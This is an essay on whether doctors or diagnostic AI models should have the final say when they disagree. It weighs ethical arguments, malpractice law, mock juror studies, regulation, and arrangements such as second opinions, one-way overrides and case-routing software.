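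In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, Funer and Wiesing (2024) reject the idea that doctors' professional autonomy is valuable for its own sake. They distinguish it from the personal autonomy a doctor has as a human being. Personal autonomy allows her to refuse, as a matter of conscience, to take part in abortion or euthanasia, so long as her refusal doesn't harm the patient or endanger their health. Professional autonomy is her freedom to judge what a patient medically needs and propose it.

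A patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, but a doctor has no similar right to recommend something that makes no medical sense. Funer and Wiesing argue that she has discretion because general rules can't cover every patient's circumstances, so patients do better when their doctors can depart from the rules. If something else would serve patients better, it may be right to limit her discretion. They think a doctor has no right to ignore an AI tool that has proved its benefit to patients. But she may, and sometimes must, reject a particular recommendation if she has arguments that it isn't best for her patient.

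In 2024, Funer and Wiesing concluded that AI's limitations meant doctors still needed this discretion. To exercise it, a doctor needs enough information about the tool, enough skill to use its output and the freedom to depart from that output when justified. Better models could weaken this conclusion while leaving the principle behind it intact. If a hospital showed that binding verdicts served patients better, taking into account their wishes as well as their health, Funer and Wiesing's reason for protecting doctors' discretion would no longer apply.

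They also quote the International Code of Medical Ethics, which forbids doctors to alter sound professional judgments because of "instructions contrary to medical considerations". An insurer's order to choose the cheaper drug would clearly be such an instruction. A verdict from a more accurate model is different, because the model's accuracy is a medical consideration. After seeing the verdict, a doctor could reasonably decide that her earlier judgment was no longer sound.

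Someone who accepts all this might still object that the hospital burdens the surgeon when it makes her cut into a patient she believes she is injuring. That burden is real even if she turns out to be wrong. But the hospital could relieve her of it without giving her the power to stop the operation, by letting her hand the patient over to a colleague, as many hospitals do for conscientious objectors. This fails in an emergency, or in a town with only one surgeon.

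### What doctors do besides diagnosing

Wachter makes his case by comparing doctors to hotel doormen. A hotel that thinks its doorman only opens the door may replace him with an automatic door, and only then discover that he also kept an eye on strangers and helped guests with their luggage. Similarly, a health system that thinks doctors only diagnose illness and pick treatments may not notice what else they do until they are gone.

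Wachter concedes to Emanuel and his *JAMA* coauthors that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to extract an accurate summary of the problem from a messy case, which many doctors until recently considered a distinctly human skill. But he thinks patients will continue to value the other things doctors bring. According to *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, he predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

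Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the doorman analogy wonderful but think it doesn't apply to medicine, because keeping a doorman doesn't kill anybody. They cite an estimate that doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. That figure shows how much is at stake, but not how many of those mistakes a model would avoid or how many new ones it would make.

They also disagree with Wachter about whether patients need a doctor to draw out the important facts. Wachter thinks they do, because patients usually don't know which details matter. He cites a 2026 Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less accurately from laypeople's descriptions than from written clinical summaries. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople were describing somebody else's illness. In their example, the case mentioned the worst headache of the patient's life, but the participant told the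 AI about a "bad headache". Someone who really had that headache would be unlikely to understate it.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer the evidence from AMIE, Google's medical conversation model. Physicians rated AMIE favourably 88% of the time for asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body, and rated doctors favourably 35% of the time. For asking about medication, the figures were 68% and 45%. But AMIE's patients were actors, so they too described illnesses they didn't have. If that is a reason to distrust the Oxford study, it is also a reason to be careful with this one. Zeltzer and colleagues' study is better evidence because its patients described their own symptoms, though it covered only common complaints.

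Both sides are mainly arguing about whether medicine needs doctors, which is a separate question from who decides when a doctor and a model disagree. A surgeon who always follows the model can still explain the operation, sit with a frightened patient and notice that the patient's husband won't manage the dressings at home. Nurses already do much of this work, usually without the final say over diagnosis. A health system could therefore agree with Wachter about the value of doctors and still make a model's diagnoses binding, or accept Emanuel and Baker-Butler's figures and keep its doctors for everything else.

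Wachter's supporters could answer that a doctor can't give this kind of care without authority. Omeljančiuk and colleagues believe that a patient needs to entrust her vulnerability to another person, and that leaving this to AI could amount to negligence. If a patient knows that her doctor can't change the decision, she may stop mentioning facts that count against it, and the doctor may stop asking. The model would then lose some of the information that made it accurate. A hospital could test these predictions by comparing what patients tell doctors who have the final say with what they tell doctors who don't.

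### Where doctors, the Pope and students stand

At its May 2026 meeting in Hanover, the German Medical Assembly, a national meeting of doctors' representatives, voted 208 to 9 for *Ärztliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz von KI* (Rubenbauer, Botzlar and colleagues, 2026), a motion on medical control over AI. It asks legislators to require a doctor to check and approve every medical decision with direct consequences for diagnosis or treatment. Such a law would apparently rule out the hypothetical screening arrangement that Eisemann and colleagues modelled, in which a program's "normal" tag becomes the woman's final result. But doctors could comply with the law and still defer to a model by approving all its verdicts.

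In the same motion, the assembly demanded that patients always be able to get a doctor's judgment and decision, including a second opinion that doesn't involve AI. This fits well with patient-centred care, since some patients will prefer a human opinion even if it is less accurate, and they are entitled to that preference. But patients can normally waive their rights, and the motion's ban on AI decisions without a doctor's approval would apply even to a patient who understood the risks and preferred the model alone. To defend the ban, the assembly would need one of the other arguments, or evidence that a doctor's approval makes such decisions safer.

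Delegates also voted 169 to 24 for *KI-Kompetenz als ärztliche Kernkompetenz* (Rubenbauer, Botzlar and colleagues, 2026), which calls the doctor's final decision an inalienable principle of medical care. The motion warns doctors against trusting automated recommendations uncritically and supports trials of AI in real clinics. Those trials could show that leaving the final decision to doctors makes some kinds of care worse, and the delegates would then have to decide whether to keep treating the principle as inalienable.

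American medical organisations take a similar position. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making", according to the *JAMA* essay. In August 2026, the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the physician's role. Axios reports that they expect individual tasks to change while physicians' main responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology, stay much the same. John Whyte, the association's head, said he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. This is a version of the doorman argument, and if he is right, a doctor could leave a test's interpretation entirely to a model and still be practising medicine.

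In November 2025, Pope Leo XIV wrote to a congress of the Pontifical Academy for Life that human relationships are irreplaceable in caring for people and that medical professionalism can never "be reduced merely to solving a problem" (*Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2025). He welcomed AI if it improves both care and the relationship between patients and those who treat them. He didn't discuss who should decide when doctor and model disagree, though people may quote him in support of the doctor. A hospital could follow his advice whichever of them has the final say.

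Future doctors have also favoured the physician. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports an October 2019 survey of 844 students who were just starting medical school in Munich. The students were asked what should happen when a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm disagree about treatment. Of those who answered, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail, 8.4% that the algorithm's should, and 30.5% that the patient should choose. Students rated each statement separately, so at least 13% must have agreed both that the physician's judgment should prevail and that the patient should choose.

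These students had a median age of 19 and had barely begun their training, and nearly two-thirds didn't feel well informed about medical AI. They answered three years before ChatGPT appeared. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what doctors think now, and even a large majority wouldn't show that following the physician is right. But it reveals a tension in the appeal to patient-centred care. Far more students would follow the physician than would let the patient choose, and more of them worried that AI could undermine physicians' autonomy (80%) than patients' autonomy (61%).

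### Reasons not to defer and reasons not to compel

Of the four arguments, only the one about patients' aims gives a doctor a reason not to defer to the model. It applies only to treatment recommendations, and only when the patient wants something other than what the model is designed to achieve. It gives the doctor no reason to reject a diagnosis or a risk estimate, because a patient's goals don't affect whether the patient has cancer. It also counts against requiring doctors to follow a model's choice of treatment, since that can leave patients with nobody who can give them what they want.

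The need for someone to answer to the patient is an objection only to requiring doctors to follow the model. A surgeon who chooses to follow it because her own exceptions have usually turned out badly can explain that decision and answer for it, which she couldn't do if the hospital had decided for her. The hospital's leaders can meet much of this objection by answering for the requirement themselves, though this is more convincing for a diagnosis than for an operation.

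Professional integrity, as Omeljančiuk and colleagues understand it, is also an objection only to forcing doctors to follow the model, because a doctor committed to the patient's good should sometimes defer to it. On Funer and Wiesing's view, integrity has no bearing on which policy serves patients better. Theirs is the more persuasive account of why doctors have authority over patients' treatment. Patients grant that authority in order to get well, and would have little reason to keep granting it if it made them worse off. The surgeon's distress is still a reason to let her step aside when somebody else can take over.

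Wachter's argument is a good reason for health systems to keep doctors, whoever makes the final decision. It is not an argument against doctors deferring to a model, or being required to, unless patients turn out to confide less in doctors who can't change the decision.

The fifth premise is therefore false for a hospital that makes a model's choice of treatment binding whatever the patient wants. The premise is much easier to accept for a narrow verdict, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, if the patient can still decide what to do about the result and the hospital takes responsibility for the model's mistakes.

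## Who answers for following or rejecting a model

Suppose an AI program flags a possible bleed on a brain scan, but the radiologist sees no bleed and reports the scan as normal. The program was right, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. If he sues, a court has to decide whether the radiologist was negligent, and a wrong reading isn't enough to prove that she was.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and harming somebody as a result. The law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent doctor in the same field, so a mistaken diagnosis isn't negligent if a competent colleague could reasonably have made the same mistake. The patient must also show that the doctor's lapse probably caused the injury.

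### How courts judge a doctor's care

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes two cases that English courts rely on. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. The court found no negligence, because a doctor may follow any practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must have a logical basis. A court can therefore reject a common practice if, for example, new technology has made it indefensible.

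American courts used to let doctors defend themselves by showing that they had followed customary practice. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes how this protection has weakened. By 2009, courts in almost half the states asked instead whether the doctor had taken reasonable care, which allows a court to find even a widespread practice negligent.

The idea goes back to a 1932 case about a tugboat, the *T.J. Hooper*, which sailed without a working radio, missed the storm warnings and lost a coal barge it was towing. Some tugs had radios and others didn't, so there was no general custom of carrying them, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In a later case he expressed negligence as a formula. Someone is negligent if

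B < PL,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. English courts don't use the formula as a test, but Berz notes that they weigh the same things.

Hand's formula closely resembles the threshold formula for deciding when to treat. In the invented group of 10,000 patients, investigating the alarms that only Model A raises does less harm than dismissing them if a miss is more than about 6.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A clinician who dismissed these alarms would look negligent if a miss were 20 times as bad, but reasonable if a miss were only 5 times as bad. In both cases, Model A makes fewer errors of both kinds than she does. So even under a purely numerical test of negligence, rejecting a better model's alarms is not always negligent.

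### Whether the law will require the better machine

Froomkin and colleagues expect malpractice law to push doctors towards following the machine. They argue that once a machine is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, courts will require its use, and hospitals that rely on human doctors instead will face negligence claims. A doctor who overrides such a machine, they say, would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk".

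X-rays are one precedent. In 1910 a court in Washington State heard that doctors used them only "as a matter of extreme care", and it refused to treat the lack of an X-ray as decisive. By 1928 an Oregon court had accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a negligence claim. Automated defibrillators, another precedent, became standard equipment for first responders about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use.

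Courts can also rely on a technology too early. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but malpractice verdicts based on the monitoring continued. The same could happen with a model that has excellent diagnostic scores but no proven effect on patients' health.

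These precedents mostly concern a duty to use a device, not a duty to follow its conclusions. A doctor who takes an X-ray still decides what it shows. The defibrillator is a closer precedent because it automatically determines whether the heart needs a shock, but a first responder rarely has a conflicting diagnosis. Froomkin and colleagues' case for a duty to follow the model therefore depends more on their reasoning about probabilities than on these examples.

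They object to the result they predict because, if doctors always act on the model's diagnosis, medical records will contain few cases where anyone tried something else, and later models trained on those records could repeat a mistake that nobody notices. They would change the law so that good care requires a doctor's meaningful participation. They concede that society's interest in keeping human judgment then conflicts with the patient's interest in the best outcome. I think that is a serious drawback, and a hospital might get much of the same benefit by having doctors independently check a sample of cases.

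Berz argues that a model's statistical superiority doesn't by itself create a duty to use or follow it. A doctor often can't tell whether the data used to train a model represent her own patients, and a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform her. Courts have also been reluctant to treat population figures as proof of what happened to an individual, as in a case about whether contraceptive pills had caused women's cardiovascular injuries. A gain for most patients can also hide harm to a minority for whom the model works badly.

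Berz's point about this particular doctor fits poorly with the standard she describes, under which courts don't have to adjust the duty of care to each person's ability. If a radiologist believes she is better than the model, she should at least have some evidence for it. The contraceptive case is also an imperfect comparison, because the court was asking what had caused past injuries, while a doctor has to choose beforehand, when probabilities may be all she has. Berz's other two reasons are much stronger, because they give the doctor grounds to doubt that the model's average applies to her patient.

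Berz and Froomkin's team disagree mainly over who decides when the evidence for a model is clear. Berz accepts that using AI may in time become part of ordinary competence, and Froomkin and colleagues are predicting what courts will do once the evidence is clear. In the tradition of the *T.J. Hooper*, a judge can decide that it is. Berz would mainly leave that decision to bodies such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. If excellent trials appeared and NICE took three years to assess them, an American court might find a doctor negligent for ignoring the model in the meantime. On Berz's approach, an English court generally shouldn't, although under *Bolitho* it could still decide that ignoring the trials was illogical.

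### Berz's two-stage test

In the first stage, before anybody uses the model, a regulator must approve it and a body such as NICE or one of the medical Royal Colleges must endorse it. Doctors also need to know what the model is for, what data its developers used and where it performs poorly. Berz would then expect a doctor to use the model or explain why she didn't. She might say that it was unavailable, that the patient had refused or that his case was outside its intended range. Unease or a few bad experiences wouldn't be enough.

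This rule also seems sensible for overriding a model's output. It resembles Grove and Meehl's advice to override a formula only for a very clear reason, and it lets doctors use what they know about a particular case. An emergency doctor who admits a bleeding patient despite a low risk score can easily explain that the patient takes blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

The second stage concerns each output. Berz thinks a doctor can have no duty to follow a recommendation unless she can understand, in clinical terms, why the model made it. A bare "malignancy risk: 0.72" wouldn't be enough. The software could also show how the tumour's size and growth rate affected the estimate, how uncertain it is, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. If an endorsed model meets this standard and the doctor still rejects its advice, she isn't automatically negligent, but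 she should have a reason that stands up to scrutiny.

I find this stage harder to accept. In Jabbour's experiment, showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray a biased model had used did little to restore their accuracy, and Berz acknowledges that such aids can overwhelm people. Berz's rule could also excuse a doctor for rejecting a model only because its output came without an explanation, even if trials had shown that the model saved lives. Courts wouldn't excuse a doctor for withholding a proven drug because nobody understood how it worked. The warning that a patient is unlike the training data is more useful than most explanations, since it helps the doctor judge whether the model's record is relevant to that patient.

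A doctor can also be negligent for following a model. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because a program found no brain tumour, when the patient does have one. If NICE had recommended the program, relying on it would normally be reasonable. But doing so might be unreasonable if the doctor used the program on a kind of patient it wasn't designed for, or ignored symptoms and laboratory results that contradicted it. When a patient's life is at stake and the program gives no discernible reason for its answer, the doctor may have to confirm it by conventional means.

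Doctors in the United States have another reason not to follow models blindly. According to the AMA, a federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor who knows that a model often misses illness in Black patients could be at fault for accepting its negative result for a Black patient without question.

Berz considers settling the remaining disagreements by letting an algorithm decide, asking a second doctor or involving the patient. An algorithm is fast and consistent but may overlook the context. A second doctor takes time and has her own biases. Patients can't be expected to judge which of two experts is right about a diagnosis, though they can help choose between treatments. Berz suggests that combining algorithmic analysis with a second opinion may be a practical compromise, and that hospitals may need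 standing panels of doctors, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists. Such a panel could hardly meet before a patient with sepsis needs antibiotics, but it could review the case afterwards and change the hospital's rules.

Deciding who is responsible depends on good records. If a hospital breaches a duty to keep evidence, a court may interpret the resulting uncertainty in the patient's favour. In *Keefe*, the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. Berz argues that hospitals should record what the model advised and how the doctor responded. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. That is short for breast screening, because a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

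### What mock jurors do

American doctors also have to worry about how jurors will apply whatever standard the law sets. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this with 1,334 adults, who read about a radiologist being sued over a missed abnormality. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the participants answered one yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

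One group read about a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage, and another read about a lung cancer that killed the patient. Each case had five versions. One didn't mention AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned its error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports 652 people in one group and 682 in the other, so each version had roughly 130 readers.

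*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had not. When the same case didn't mention AI, just over 56% did (Medicine@Brown, 2025). In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient's family when the AI had flagged the cancer. In both cases, jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

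Some of this extra blame may be fair, because a correct warning is evidence, and ignoring it can be worse than missing something without a warning. But whether it was unreasonable to ignore the warning depends on how often the program raises false alarms. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the program's error rate.

Even then, jurors could hear the wrong error rate. Of Model A's 1,210 alarms, 760 (63%) are false, but of the 590 that the clinician disagrees with, 510 (86%) are false. The second figure is the relevant one in a lawsuit about a rejected alarm, and a hospital can calculate it only if it has recorded clinicians' independent judgments and followed up the patients.

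A later experiment by the same researchers suggests that jurors also care about procedure. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a case about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. All 282 participants read that the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist missed it. In one version she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of jurors found against her in the first version and about 53% in the second.

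The second reading lowered the radiologist's legal risk to roughly what it was when nobody mentioned AI, though that figure comes from the earlier experiment. It didn't help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. It might not help other patients much either, since physicians in the heart-sound experiment were no more accurate overall when they recorded their own judgment first. Hospitals could therefore adopt double reading because it impresses jurors, and it would take up time that radiologists need for other patients.

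These percentages are a poor guide to how many lawsuits doctors would lose, because they are the opinions of individuals who read a short story. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and in England judges normally decide such claims without a jury. The comparisons between versions of the story are more informative, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

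### Why doctors may defer or order more tests

Fear of a lawsuit can affect a doctor's decisions even if she never loses one. Of the 590 patients whom only Model A flags, 80 are ill. If a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor does less harm by dismissing these alarms.

But her own interests favor following the model. Any of the 80 ill patients might sue her for dismissing a correct alarm, while few of the 510 healthy ones would sue over a needless scan. A court will not hear about the 510 times she was right to override the model. She therefore has a reason to act as if a miss were far more than 5 times as bad as a needless scan, whatever her patients think. Bernstein worries that this kind of defensive medicine would lead to more follow-up scans, higher costs and more anxiety for patients.

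The same fear could help patients if the model were different or the illness more dangerous. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a clinician who investigates all 590 patients reduces harm, and fear of a lawsuit may correct her tendency to override the model too often. But any benefit would be mostly luck, because jurors who don't know a model's error rate can't blame doctors more for ignoring a good model than for ignoring a bad one.

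Legal pressure also works less well when the program wrongly marks a scan as normal. If a radiologist suspects a cancer that the program has missed, she can usually order a test without much legal risk. If she misses it too, her mistake looks more excusable to jurors because the program also found nothing. So the threat of blame encourages her to accept the program's alarms but gives her less reason to look hard at scans it has marked as normal.

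### What the rules on overriding require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, a year later than to most other high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

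A hospital could satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act with a working override button even if its doctors are afraid to press it. The article covers what the system and its overseers can do, but not who compensates a patient when a doctor wrongly overrides the model. National law still governs that, because the EU withdrew its planned directive on AI liability.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. It is advice to governments and doesn't bind courts, though a lawyer could cite it as evidence of good practice.

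The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance on decision support has the narrower purpose of explaining which software the agency regulates as a medical device. Software that makes recommendations to doctors can be exempt if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its advice and needn't rely mainly on it. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. The requirement that doctors can review the basis for the advice resembles Berz's demand for interpretability, but it helps determine how the agency treats the software, not whether a doctor was negligent.

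Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the agency is also considering a new framework for AI devices. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well their systems work, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Better monitoring could also help courts by supplying the error rates that jurors need.

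### Whether a right to override is real if the doctor takes the blame

A person can have a real right to make a decision and still have to answer for it. Surgeons, for example, can choose how to operate and still be sued for operating carelessly. Patients would have good reason to object if a doctor could override a model for no reason and owe them nothing when the decision went wrong.

A doctor's right to override a model means little if overriding it with good reason carries much more legal risk than following it with equally good reason. Bernstein's experiments suggest that this can happen, but they don't measure how often, because none of them compared a well-explained override with a well-explained decision to follow the model.

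Giving doctors the final say can protect the company that made the model. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer wasn't liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause helps shift liability for the software's mistakes to the people who use it, even though it may sound like respect for clinical judgment.

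Public attitudes may reinforce this. Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that had adopted the technology. The researchers attribute this to the perception that doctors control how the technology is used. That perception is least accurate where a hospital requires doctors to use the model and gives them two minutes to check each result.

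*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal losses. In November the association called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and others that require a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors from its use.

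The last proposal is the easiest to defend, because whoever takes a decision away from the doctor should answer for it. A hospital that expects to pay for a model's mistakes also has a reason to test the model properly. There is also a good case for protecting a doctor who couldn't have known that a model was using incomplete laboratory results, which is one of the association's concerns.

But a shield for doctors who use AI as intended could discourage them from overriding it. Suppose the law protects a radiologist who accepts a program's mistaken all-clear. If she rejects a correct alarm and the patient is harmed, the program didn't cause the injury, so the shield might not apply and she would face jurors who know that the program was right. The shield would remove her legal risk in following the program when it is wrong, but not her risk in overriding it. The association says that AI should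 support physicians' judgment, but this version of the shield would encourage them to defer to the program.

Lawmakers could avoid this by treating both decisions alike. A doctor who recorded a good clinical reason at the time would have the same protection whether she followed the model or overrode it, and a doctor who gave the case no thought would have none. Courts could use Berz's test to decide which reasons are good enough. Hospitals would have to give doctors time to write down their reasons, and at some hospitals doctors would probably just click through a menu of stock reasons.

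Equal protection may leave an injured patient with nothing, however. If a doctor reasonably overrides a model that was right, neither she nor the developer is at fault. Ordinary negligence law already leaves many patients uncompensated, but broad protection would add more. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation might suit some areas where courts can't realistically work out who was responsible. A no-fault fund could pay the man with the brain bleed whether the radiologist had followed the program or overruled it, but somebody else would then have to make sure that she was careful.

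## Ways of dividing the decision between clinician and model

A hospital can divide the final say between the clinician and the model. It can send disagreements to another doctor, limit when clinicians may override the model, or let the model act alone on one kind of case. Each arrangement prevents some errors and causes others.

### One patient, three responses

Pozzi and colleagues find three proposals in the literature: the clinician should defer to the model, she should be able to overrule it, or another doctor should give an opinion. They apply all three to their hypothetical patient, who has a clot in the lung.

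A patient arrives at the emergency department with shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a racing heart, and is found to have a small lung clot. Doctors normally give blood thinners for lung clots because as many as 30% of people with an untreated one die. But a clot this small may not need treatment, and the patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. The hospital's model, PE-TER, performs about as well as its doctors. It recommends a full dose of blood thinners because similar patients did best on one. Dr. Parker prefers close monitoring, partly because the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners.

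If Parker defers to the model, she acts on what happened to earlier patients and sets aside what her own patient told her. Pozzi and colleagues object that good performance doesn't make a model an authority whose output replaces all other evidence. They also think researchers often exaggerate how accurate these models are. Recent studies weaken the second objection for diagnosis, but they don't show which treatment is best when guidelines leave the choice open.

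If Parker overrules PE-TER, she may waste useful information. The model's advice could prompt her to consider a short course of blood thinners, an option that neither had proposed and that she could miss if the only question were whose recommendation to follow. Suppose that, of 100 patients like this one, monitoring alone would leave 4 with a dangerous clot and 1 with a serious bleed. The full dose would leave 1 with a clot and 6 with a bleed, and the short course would leave 2 with each. If the two harms are equally bad, the short course is best, with 4 patients harmed, compared with 5 under monitoring and 7 under the full dose.

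The delay from seeking a second opinion matters less here than Pozzi and colleagues suggest, because Parker plans to wait and watch and could phone a colleague in the meantime.

One view is that disagreement between doctor and model can be valuable, and that we shouldn't assume one side has to win. This is persuasive for treatments that come in different doses, but less helpful when a doctor must either admit a patient or send him home. A doctor who always looked for a compromise would also do worse whenever the model was simply right.

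### Calling in another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a rule of disagreement for diagnosis in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. The physician in charge makes a diagnosis first, and nothing more is required unless an autonomous system contradicts it, in which case another physician must give an opinion.

Kempt and Nagel argue that two doctors can exchange reasons until one persuades the other, but a doctor can't do this with a model. She has to accept a diagnosis she can't check or reject it without being able to say where it went wrong. They compare her to a doctor whose colleague, known for his accuracy, gives a different diagnosis and dies before they can discuss it. They think it would be wrong for her to simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it. But if he was usually right when they differed, the patient would be better off if she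 adopted it, even though he has died.

The number of errors the rule prevents depends on how independent the second doctor is. In the invented group of 10,000 patients, the clinician and Model A disagree on 1,320. The table assumes that the second doctor is exactly as accurate as the first.

| Who settles the disagreements | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The first clinician | 100 | 950 |
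| Model A | 50 | 760 |
| A second doctor whose errors are unrelated to theirs | 42 | 371 |
| A second doctor who repeats the first one's verdict in half the cases | 71 | 660 |

With an independent second doctor, the rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the model alone, even though she is less accurate than the model. If she follows the first doctor half the time, the rule does less harm than the model only when a miss is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital should therefore hide the first doctor's verdict from her. The rule also costs much less than having two doctors assess everyone, because it needs her for only 13% of patients. These figures are invented, and hospitals would need a trial to find out how independent real second doctors are.

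The rule leaves 270 patients about whom the clinician and the model are both wrong. Jongsma and Sand object that agreement also needs justifying. Ploug (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, would give patients that right. A second opinion could catch some of these errors, but only for patients who think to ask.

Doctors could also get around the rule by looking at the model's answer first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, worry that a doctor might then construct a diagnosis to match it, so that no disagreement appeared. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has made her own diagnosis. Waiting for the doctor loses some of the time AI could save. The rule also can't work where there is no doctor, and Kempt and Nagel accept that the need for care there outweighs their worries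 about responsibility.

### Asking for a reason

An arrangement that takes fewer resources lets the clinician override the model without anyone else's approval if she records why. The requirement is meant to discourage overrides she can't justify.

The doctor in the earlier example overrode the model rightly in 30 cases and wrongly in 60, which left 130 errors in total. If she had to give a reason for each override, and this stopped 30 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones, the total would fall to 110. The requirement would do harm if it stopped more right overrides than wrong ones, which could happen if her best overrides come from experience she finds hard to put into words.

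The best evidence for requiring clinicians to justify overriding a model comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing in 47 American primary care practices, published in *JAMA* in 2016. Daniella Meeker and colleagues had software ask some clinicians to justify prescribing antibiotics for infections that don't need them, and the justification appeared in the patient's record. Needless prescribing fell from 23% of visits to 5%, compared with a fall from 24% to 13% in the control group. But clinicians already knew that these prescriptions were usually wrong, so the trial doesn't show whether having to justify overrides of a diagnostic model would lead them to drop the bad ones and keep the good ones.

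If a hospital asks clinicians for reasons only when they override the model, accepting the model's output becomes easier than overriding it, which could worsen automation bias. The hospital could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where clinicians agree with the model.

### Overriding in one direction only

In 2015 a computer stopped a train on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the English theme park Alton Towers. Staff overrode the computer and restarted the ride, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people. Pozzi and colleagues use the accident to show that people can do harm by overruling a machine. The accident is an even better argument for letting people overrule a machine in one direction only. Few people would mind if staff stopped a ride that the computer would have let run, but staff should not be able to restart one that it had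 stopped.

A hospital could similarly let a doctor add tests that the model did not recommend, but not cancel tests that it did. This reduces misses but adds false alarms. In the invented group, acting on every alarm from either the doctor or Model A leads to 30 fewer misses and 700 more false alarms than following Model A alone. A doctor who added tests more selectively could do better.

In the German screening programme, radiologists found 20 cancers in women whose images the AI had tagged as normal, which is some evidence for letting doctors add tests. The case for forbidding them to cancel tests the AI calls for is weaker, because all 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected would then have led to further tests, and most of those women were probably healthy. Patients would also need to keep their right to refuse tests.

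The arrangement only makes sense when one direction is clearly safer, and neither is for the patient with the lung clot. Giving blood thinners risks a bleed, and withholding them risks a larger clot. A hospital that let Parker add drugs but not withhold them would therefore protect the patient from the wrong danger about as often as the right one.

### Software that chooses which cases to hand over

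So far the model and the clinician both assess every patient. A hospital could instead use software to decide which of them handles each case.

Google researchers published an early version, CoDoC, in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It uses the confidence score from an existing diagnostic model, without analysing scans itself, and learns from past cases how often the model and the clinicians were right at each level of confidence. If clinicians did better than the model when its score was between, say, 30% and 60%, CoDoC sends new cases in that range to a clinician and leaves the others to the model. Peng and colleagues proved that simply trusting whoever is more confident can fail. CoDoC differs from that approach because it uses data on who was right.

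On records from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual system of two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested. All of these results come from simulations on old records.

Using the software might change clinicians' accuracy. CoDoC learned from radiologists who had read ordinary screening images, few of which show cancer. If it passed them only the doubtful ones, they would see cancer more often. Radiologists reading sets with many cancers find more of them but raise many more false alarms, so their past accuracy could be a poor guide to their accuracy with the system. A hospital would have to keep measuring it after introducing the system.

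Software can also divide cases well but still miss too many patients. Alur and colleagues' partly automated rule for bleeding patients was less sensitive than guidelines call for.

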